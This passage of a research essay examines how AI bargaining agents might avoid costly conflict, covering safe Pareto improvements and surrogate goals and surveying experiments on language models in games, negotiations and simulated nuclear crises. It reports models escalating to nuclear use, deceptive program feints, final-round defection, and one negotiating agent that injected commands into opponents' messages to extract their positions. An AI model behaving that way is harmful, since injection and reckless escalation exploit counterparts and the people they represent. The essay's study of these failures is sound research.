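A more flexible kind of renegotiation partly solves the selection problem. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a clash. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. If they don't, both programs return to their defaults. The agents have to share the rule, but they have little reason to disagree about it, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule.

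DiGiovanni and colleagues use this method to guarantee each agent what they call its Pareto meet minimum, the least it gets in any efficient outcome. In the 40/60 game, each agent is guaranteed 40, compared with 10 from a fight.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs both demand 60 and would otherwise fight. Alice adds to her set every outcome in which Bob gets exactly 40 and she gets at least 40. Bob adds every outcome in which Alice gets exactly 40 and he gets at least 40. The only outcome both add is 40 each, so unless they already accept something better, they each get 40 instead of fighting.

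Adding these outcomes seems safe for Alice when she would otherwise get 10. If Bob accepts none of them, nothing changes, and if he accepts one, she gets at least 40. But what she adds has to depend on Bob's set. Suppose that against some version of Bob, renegotiating would have given her 55 and him 38. If her set always included 40 each, the rule might pick that, and she would lose 15. She therefore adds only outcomes that give her at least what she would otherwise have got, which against this Bob means outcomes that give him 40 and her at least 55.

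Bob might also read her larger set and withdraw an outcome that she would have preferred. The theorem therefore assumes that each agent is certain of two things:

- A program that never renegotiates treats a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default.
- If an agent adds only these outcomes to its set, the other's set either stays the same or grows by some of the same outcomes.

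Theorem 3 then shows that an agent never expects to do worse by adding the outcomes to its program. So if agents are in a subjective equilibrium in which someone gets less than the minimum, there is another in which both have added the outcomes and both get at least the minimum. The theorem doesn't show that agents would add them, because an agent might expect to do equally well without them. To conclude that they would, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an agent includes more outcomes whenever it expects to do no worse by including them.

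The agents can still hold badly mistaken beliefs about each other's demands, including the beliefs that led both to demand 60. But they have to be certain about how others respond to renegotiation, and DiGiovanni describes how this could fail. Bob might refuse to renegotiate and demand more from anyone who does, because he treats renegotiation as a rough sign of softness. Alice's clause against opponents who looked at her program relied on the same kind of inference.

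These incentives don't guarantee the players more than this floor. Suppose Alice hopes that Bob will accept 60 for her and 40 for him after a clash. If she also offers an even split, he can remove the 60–40 outcome from his set and get 50 instead of 40, so she may prefer not to offer it. Offering 40 each doesn't give him a reason to remove that outcome, because he already gets 40 from it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in any game where the players' interests partly conflict, some subjective equilibria leave them no better off than this floor, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

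### When any split is possible

The floor of 40 comes from the rule that agents can demand only 40 or 60. If they can demand any share of the 100 units, giving everything to Bob is also efficient, since Alice could get more only if he got less. The same is true of giving everything to Alice, so the least either agent can get in an efficient outcome is 0.

A floor of 0 doesn't help agents who would get 10 each from a fight, since they already do better than that. But if a fight is worth −140 to each, the floor leaves each at least 140 better off. The theorem ensures that no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. This guarantee matters little in a dispute over a meeting time, but it matters a lot when the alternative is a war that destroys most of what both sides value.

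It also explains why Bob gains nothing by being more demanding toward an agent that renegotiates. In the 40/60 game, if Alice insists on 60, Bob gets 40 if he concedes and 40 from her fallback if he insists on 60 too. Alice might also offer the fallback only if Bob demands no more from her than he would if she didn't renegotiate. If he raises his demand because she renegotiates, he loses the fallback and they fight.

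The published algorithm doesn't yet include this condition. It offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates in the same way, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that this invites exploitation. He thinks a conditional offer would fix the problem but says he and his colleagues still need to check the details.

### Why demands may rise

Even with a conditional offer, the main difficulty remains that both agents may demand more from the start because they expect the floor to protect them. With a floor of 40 in the 40/60 game, demanding 60 gets Alice 60 if Bob demands 40, and 40 if he demands 60. Demanding 40 gets her 40 either way. Demanding 60 never leaves her worse off, so she may as well do it, and the same is true for Bob. If both demand 60, they clash every time, get 40 each, and waste 20 units.

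The bargainers could end up worse off with the floor than without it. Suppose that without it they would reach one of the efficient splits 90% of the time, with each equally likely to get the larger share, and fight the other 10%. If a fight is worth 10 to each, each would average 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 without the floor, compared with 40 if the floor leads both to demand 60. But if a fight were worth −140 to each, they would average only 31 without the floor, so the floor would help them even though they would clash every time.

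The problem is less severe when agents can demand any split, because a clash still leaves them with less than a moderate demand would have. The table shows how confident Alice must be to demand 60 instead of 40, assuming Bob demands one or the other.

| Possible demands | Payoff from a fight | Payoff from a clash with the floor | Demand 60 without the floor if Bob's chance of demanding 60 is below | Demand 60 with the floor if it is below |
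|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 40 or 60 | 10 | 40 | 40% | 100% |
| Only 40 or 60 | −140 | 40 | 10% | 100% |
| Any split | 10 | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Any split | −140 | 0 | 10% | 33% |

Take the last row, and suppose Alice and Bob each see a 20% chance that the other will demand 60. Without the floor, both demand 40 and get it. With the floor, both demand 60, clash, and get nothing. The SPI has made the clash cheaper, as promised, but there would have been no clash without it. (If they foresee each other's boldness, each will raise its estimate above 20%, and one or both may go back to 40.)

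Insurance creates a similar problem, known as moral hazard, when people take more risks because someone else will cover the damage. If everyone renegotiates, the damage here is limited because no agent can fall below the floor. But a bolder agent may also meet counterparts that don't renegotiate, and could end up at war with them. Suppose 90% of the agents Alice might meet renegotiate, and agents of both kinds demand 60 with a 20% chance. She averages about 45 by demanding 60, so she prefers it to the certain 40. But in 2% of her encounters she fights a war worth −140 to each side, which she would have avoided if the floor hadn't existed.

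### Keeping demands unchanged

Agents may therefore refuse to take part in an SPI unless they know it won't lead others to demand more. DiGiovanni describes two conditions they might impose.

*Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. Suppose Alice's program breaks this condition by demanding 60 from agents that renegotiate and 40 from everyone else. If Bob wants 60, he will stay out and get it, because if he took part, their demands would clash and he would get only the floor. The condition holds automatically when agents choose their programs independently of each other and their renegotiation programs keep the default demands.

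But participation independence doesn't stop demands from rising in advance. In the example with 90% renegotiators, Alice's program satisfies the condition because it demands 60 from everyone, whether or not they take part. Yet she raised her demand because she expected most of them to take part.

*Foreknowledge independence* rules this out. It requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part. Alice would have demanded 40 if she had known this, so she has to demand 40 now. Clashes then remain as rare as they were without the SPI, and Alice never fights an agent outside the scheme if she would have settled with that agent without the SPI.

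DiGiovanni says the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is still unclear, though some SPI researchers consider it important. Avoiding wars with agents that don't use SPIs seems a good reason to want it. But it is harder to achieve, because once Alice knows that a clash does less harm, demanding 40 is no longer in her interest.

A surrogate goal can solve this if Bob first gives it to his agent and then lets the agent decide which threats to resist. The agent cares about burned money as much as about lost sales, so it is no bolder than before. If Bob instead sets the policy himself, knowing that Alice will only burn money, he has little to lose by telling the agent to refuse everything. Even if he leaves the decision to the agent, he may have taken other risks before giving it the goal. Oesterheld worried that someone who expects to use surrogate goals in twenty years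 could make many decisions differently until then, including decisions about how to train the AI.

Token games depend on timing in the same way. The rescaling in Chicken with Concede keeps the temptation to dare constant during the game, but it doesn't help if the players have already made bolder commitments because they knew a token game was coming.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Surrogate goals work only if an agent treats harmless threats as seriously as real ones, and a language model might easily fail to do this. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether they could make models behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In each case, the model could only give in or refuse. They compared four methods:

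- *Prompting:* they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning:* they trained the model further, using its responses to ordinary threats as the correct responses to the matching threats to burn money.
- *Three-step scaffolding:* they called the model separately to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version.
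- *Scaffolding with fine-tuning:* they used the same three steps, but trained a model specifically for the rewriting.

The scaffolding keeps the steps separate so that, when the model chooses whether to give in, its input doesn't include the fact that the original threat was harmless. With that information, it might refuse more often, and Alice would have a reason to return to ordinary threats. If the detection and rewriting were perfect, the model would respond to both kinds of threat the same way.

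Oesterheld and colleagues found that fine-tuning and one of the three-step methods matched the responses about equally well, and both did much better than prompting. A simple instruction is therefore a poor way to implement a surrogate goal, at least in the models they tested.

They also checked for side effects. A model with this surrogate goal shouldn't protect money from burning when nobody is making a threat, or give in to threats that harm neither Bob nor the surrogate goal. It should also remain as capable as before, so they ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The three-step approach had the fewest side effects, since it changes the model's input only when that input is a surrogate threat. Prompting and fine-tuning had strong undesirable effects on some tests and models, but not others.

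The fine-tuning experiments all used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Newer models may follow a prompt more precisely or suffer different side effects, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for them. The scenarios also tested only the target's response. Alice never had to decide which threat to make, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to harmless threats. A free-text reply would need a further step to translate it back into the original situation, and an error in any step could make the agent softer or tougher than its owner wanted.

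### Whether agents would use SPIs unaided

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs would probably use SPIs without help, but he says they could lose the chance by losing the incentive to take part or by making the SPI impossible to carry out.

Incentives depend partly on the order of commitments. The theorem about the floor assumes that agents commit independently. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the main argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but says this needs closer checking. If SPIs turn out to be less attractive when one agent commits first, waiting could be a mistake. An AI that locks in its demands early might also lose the chance to use a surrogate goal, if it must adopt one before making any other bargaining commitment.

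Bob also has to verify how Alice's program would have treated him if he hadn't renegotiated, which may be impossible if she is a neural network whose behavior he can't predict from its code. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may be easier to verify, since Bob might only have to confirm that Alice has changed her agent's goals and handed the decision over to it.

Developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In DiGiovanni's example, they forbid the AI to change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible protection against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when the AI couldn't reach any human. DiGiovanni thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment, though that depends on the AI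 recognising a genuine surrogate goal and not using the exception to justify some other change.

Even if nobody closes off the option, agents may not use it before the first serious conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether reading about SPIs improves their decisions. In its researchers' experience, current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs even with substantial context. This evidence is informal and limited to today's systems, but it gives some reason to doubt that the first AIs able to make binding commitments will know how to make them safely.

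## What people, states and AI systems have done

People have long had safer ways to settle disputes than fighting, but they don't always use them in time. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Two participants, playing the motorcyclist and the driver, read the same case materials and tried to agree on a settlement. If they failed, a judge set the payment. Delay cost both of them legal fees.

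When participants learned which side they were on before reading the materials, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Those who already knew their role interpreted the same facts in their own favour, so each side predicted a ruling more favourable to itself than the other side did. In another experiment, when researchers asked participants to list the weaknesses in their own case, the failure rate fell from 35% to 4%.

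Neither side had private information about the case, so the experiments show that bargaining can break down without it. They also measure how often this happens, though only for people in this dispute. They don't show that holding out was rational. A forecast of the judge's decision shouldn't depend on which role the forecaster plays, and the participants who held out probably did so because of a bias.

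### Disagreement between people

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined the results of 37 papers on the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder rejects the proposer's offer. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Some responders may have preferred getting nothing to accepting an offer they found insulting. But both players would usually have preferred an even split to nothing, so most of these rejections still count as costly conflict.

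The proposers may have taken a sensible risk. Someone who keeps 70% and expects one offer in five to be rejected earns 56% on average, more than the 50% from a safe even split. Whether a given proposer was rational depends on what they knew about responders, which can't be inferred from a rejection rate.

People also tend to reach agreement very late. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) found in several experiments that many agreements came in the last seconds before time ran out. Waiting makes sense if the other side might give in first, but it leaves no time to correct a misjudgement. Laboratory games run by Oprea and colleagues suggest that experience doesn't necessarily remove the risk either.

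### Strikes and wars

Cramton and Tracy's *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (1992) covers some 5,000 contract negotiations at large private employers in the United States between 1970 and 1989. Roughly one in ten led to a strike. Nearly half led to a holdout, in which the old contract expired and employees kept working under its terms during the talks. Holdouts can be costly too, but usually much less so than strikes. Most of the disagreements were therefore holdouts, and counting them as strikes would greatly exaggerate the damage.

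For states, the usual source is the Correlates of War project, whose list of militarised disputes goes back to 1816. About 5% of these disputes became wars. The list includes only disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used military force, and leaves out those that diplomats settled earlier, so the chance of war per disagreement is much lower than 5%. States also choose their disputes, and may avoid provoking opponents who look sure to fight, so the rate wouldn't apply to two states placed in a dispute at random.

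Both records show that costly conflict is possible but not inevitable, since most negotiations and disputes end without it. However, unions and governments have private information and can't always keep their promises, so we can't use these records to estimate how much conflict would remain among agents without those problems.

### How language models divide a resource

Language models have mostly made cautious demands. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In one game, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their claims total more than 100. When models played each other, their average demands were between 32% and 51% of the total. In Chicken and similar games, 20 of the 25 models took the risky option less than 9% of the time.

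We can't tell from these averages how often demands clashed. Two models that always demand 50 never clash, but two that each demand 40 half the time and 60 otherwise have the same average and clash in a quarter of their encounters if they choose independently. The nine frontier models in the study, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, faced only opponents with fixed strategies, and only once in each condition. The results therefore can't show how two of those models would treat each other.

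Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, tested 15 models on realistic stories instead of abstract payoffs. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, which covered AI risks such as military escalation and medical malpractice and each had the structure of a simple game. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, played both sides. In the 379 Chicken scenarios, both sides held back 77% of the time, compared with 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cobben and colleagues suggest that the disastrous outcome when neither side backs down deterred even models that often defected in other games. Results in Chicken varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching the best joint outcome in 92% of scenarios and Qwen3 8B in 36%.

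In most of these stories mutual restraint is the best joint result, whereas in the 40/60 game it wastes 20 units. The game known as Battle of the Sexes is a closer match, because both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. The models chose the same option in 47% of the 141 Battle of the Sexes scenarios, slightly below the 50% expected from random choice. The rate was 23% for GPT-5 Nano and 68% for Claude Opus 4.5. Playing against a copy didn't solve the problem, since two copies that each choose their own side's favourite will always choose different options. This is direct evidence that current models can fail to coordinate, and that some often do when they can't communicate.

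Some models coordinate better when they play a game repeatedly. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had four models play Battle of the Sexes over several rounds. In the first round, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose different options from their counterparts. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, but Llama still mostly failed to coordinate.

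People often solve the repeated game by taking turns. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 did badly against a partner that alternated between the two options, because it failed to join this fair arrangement. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the finding is better evidence that models can fail in this way than that current models do.

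### Expecting the other side to yield

Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve outcomes by adding to the prompts a description of messages between the players, binding contracts, penalties, payments or a mediator. Each addition improved joint outcomes on average across all the games. In Chicken, though, mutual crashes among the six models in this part of the study rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Models often went straight after learning that the other side would swerve.

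Each side drew the correct conclusion from what it had read, and they crashed because both had read something similar. Alice and Bob are in a similar position when each thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other will demand 60. The experiment shows that such a clash can easily arise once something makes both sides confident.

The result supports Clifton's worry that partly reliable commitments could encourage threats. It doesn't show that the gamble was rational, because the confidence behind it came from the researchers' wording. A careful player might have asked whether the other side had received the same assurance. The contracts also weren't real commitments. If software had bound one player to swerve, the other could have gone straight without a crash.

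The mediator did best overall, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. It gave each player a private recommendation, coordinated with the other player's. This is like the coin that Alice and Bob could toss for the larger share, except that a trusted third party tosses it and tells each of them what to do.

### Negotiations that end without a deal

In the games above, models choose without talking. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a tournament in which agents could bargain at length. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents over a chair, a lease and a job. The agent with the best combined results reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. That rate was among the highest, so most agents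 must have failed to agree in about a fifth or more of their negotiations.

This isn't quite a rate of costly conflict, because the agents knew they could walk away, and walking away is wasteful only when some deal would have suited both sides. All the agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

Those differences fit the trade-off in the 40/60 game fairly well. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got fewer points per deal. In negotiations over several issues, where there was more to gain by agreeing, they still scored higher overall. Agents with more dominant instructions got better terms when they agreed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of dominance on how often agents agreed, so the tournament provides little evidence that tougher agents must accept more failed negotiations to get better terms.

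One contestant's agent embedded commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, and then pressed them for more. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the tournament. Bargainers who could face such an attack have a reason to restrict what they read from each other, in addition to the strategic reason DiGiovanni gives.

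Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups choosing among four possible plans, two of which would have benefited every group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the single plan to put to a vote, and if any of the three voted no, every group got its fallback payoff.

The representative whose group stood to lose points always asked for a plan that would help all three groups, and the proposer knew that it needed three yes votes. But only 6 of 60 games ended in a mutually beneficial agreement. In the other 54, the proposer chose a plan under which one group lost points, and that group's representative vetoed it. Those 54 games were costly conflict in the strict sense, because every group did worse than it would have under another plan the proposer could have chosen.

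The proposer was also making a mistake, since picking plans at random would have offered a mutual gain about half the time. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, which it could have worked out from the payoffs it already had, the number of agreements rose from 6 to 31. Throughout, the voters approved all 37 plans that helped everyone and blocked all 83 that hurt someone. These breakdowns show that a current model can miss an available deal, but a more capable proposer would probably avoid most of them, so they are weak evidence about the agents in DiGiovanni's argument.

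In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule and only two passed under unanimity. Majority rule prevents a single group from blocking a deal, as in the model by Miettinen and Vanberg, but here every deal it allowed was made by two groups at the expense of the third. Both deals reached under unanimity benefited all three groups.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side publicly announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

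| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the simulation, Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more violent one to represent accidents and miscommunication. The simulation disclosed the accident to the model whose action it had replaced, but showed the opponent only the attack.

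No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats weren't very effective. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. An agent that knew this record would have little reason to be confident that its own threat would work.

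In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. People in the experiments by Roth and colleagues also left things to the last moment, but they used it to agree. In an ordinary bargaining experiment, both sides lose the money if they miss the deadline, which gives them a reason to settle. In Payne's games, whichever side was ahead at the deadline won, so the other side had little left to lose.

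If yielding in the 40/60 game got Alice just 15 instead of 40, the highest risk of conflict she would accept to demand 60 would rise from 40% to 90%. A crisis can therefore make a bargainer bolder even when war is terrible, if giving in has become almost as bad.

Payne's games also illustrate DiGiovanni's doubt about predicting a counterpart from its past behaviour. In one of them, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th, Gemini cited this record and forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. Gemini had plenty of data about its opponent, but only from turns when defeat wasn't yet imminent.

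These percentages aren't estimates of how often AI systems would start a war. There were only 21 games, and the deadlines came with different crisis stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. The models played assigned characters, some described as risk-tolerant or unpredictable, in stories where backing down could bring further losses. Every game had a winner, so escalation was often rewarded. The study shows that three fairly recent models can escalate a dispute to nuclear use, but it doesn't establish that both sides would have preferred some available settlement, which is a requirement for costly conflict.

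### Commitments that agents can check

The leaders in Payne's study were free to act differently from what they had announced, and they did so about 30% of the time. Agents in DiGiovanni's model can prove what they will do, and a few experiments have begun to give language models a similar ability.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which players write programs that can read each other's code, as in the Scheduling Game. The researchers first tested whether models understand such code. A model was shown one of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether the strategy would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

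They then had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs over ten rounds, revising them each round after seeing the opponent's previous submission. Some agents had instructions to cooperate, some to maximise their own payoff and some to deceive. The programs came to include imitation, defences against exploitation and, from the deceptive agents, feints. Deception gave these agents little advantage over their opponents.

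These programs are conditional commitments that the other side can check. But they played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where players do best together if each leaves the other's coins alone, and neither game is a bargaining problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models to write policies that respond to each other's code, and extends the approach from simple matrix games to a foraging task.

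Other experiments use commitments that take effect only once everyone has accepted them. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), learning agents propose a joint plan, and the environment enforces it only if all of them commit; otherwise each chooses freely. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets language models negotiate and sign contracts in a bargaining task over several resources, and reports that they perform poorly when their positions are asymmetric. These commitments help agents keep an agreement they have reached, but don't let one bargainer bind itself to a demand before the other has agreed to anything.

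A contract that the parties can reopen protects them less. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such contracts did not prevent hold-up, in which one side invests and the other then exploits the fact that the money is already spent. The study includes Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest models in any of these experiments, but only where it tests what happens when the investor sets the price.

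Apparently nobody has yet published an experiment in which AI agents compete for a good, bind themselves to conditional demands of their own choosing, and can verify each other's demands. The surrogate-goal experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues tested only how a model responds to a threat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's method could be adapted fairly easily. Two models could write programs for the Scheduling Game and submit them once, without seeing each other's earlier code. Researchers could then count how often the programs clashed, ask each model beforehand what it expected of the other, and check whether it had good grounds for that expectation. A further version could let each agent read the other's program first, and let programs respond to having been read, to test whether agents demand more from an opponent who has read their program.

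### From present models to higher stakes

Evidence about how today's AI models behave matters because companies already use AI to negotiate. Walmart began using an automated system for supplier contracts in 2022, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. Later bargainers may also descend from today's models and keep some of their habits. Affonso found that four frontier Anthropic models from two generations each cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

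Some causes of breakdown also don't depend on weak reasoning. Better reasoning wouldn't by itself remove the temptation that appeared when Cobben and colleagues introduced contracts into the game of Chicken. An AI trained on human writing might also pick up the self-serving view of fairness that Babcock and Loewenstein found in people.

A company's models can behave very differently from one version to the next. In Affonso's cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and its later GPT-5 Nano less than 2%. Google's models moved in the opposite direction, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Forecasts of the newer models based on the older ones would have been badly wrong for both companies.

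Wording also strongly affects how models behave. Cobben and colleagues presented games to models as stories and found that adding explicit payoffs made many models more self-interested. When they removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma, models defected about 91% of the time. An advanced bargainer with a precise representation of its situation might behave more like the models given only numbers.

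The stakes in these experiments were also imaginary or very small. In the bargaining game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-oss-120B played against recorded human choices, and players who disagreed over an item each lost 20% of its value. A language model in a simulated war loses nothing. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs that models had recognised the test and changed their behaviour to pass it, and found them in only 0.34% of the reasoning they sampled. This is some evidence that the models weren't just acting to pass the test, but it doesn't show that they would act the same way with real power at stake.

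Higher stakes could make AI bargainers more cautious or more aggressive. Models held back more in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, apparently because a crash was so bad, but GPT-5.2 became far more violent when it faced certain defeat. The effect of verifiable commitments is just as hard to predict from these results. They would remove the bluffing and broken promises common in Payne's games and allow safeguards, such as renegotiation, that no model in these studies could use. But they would also let an agent make a demand it could no longer withdraw.

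An AI system may also behave differently in a one-off encounter than in a repeated one. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate.
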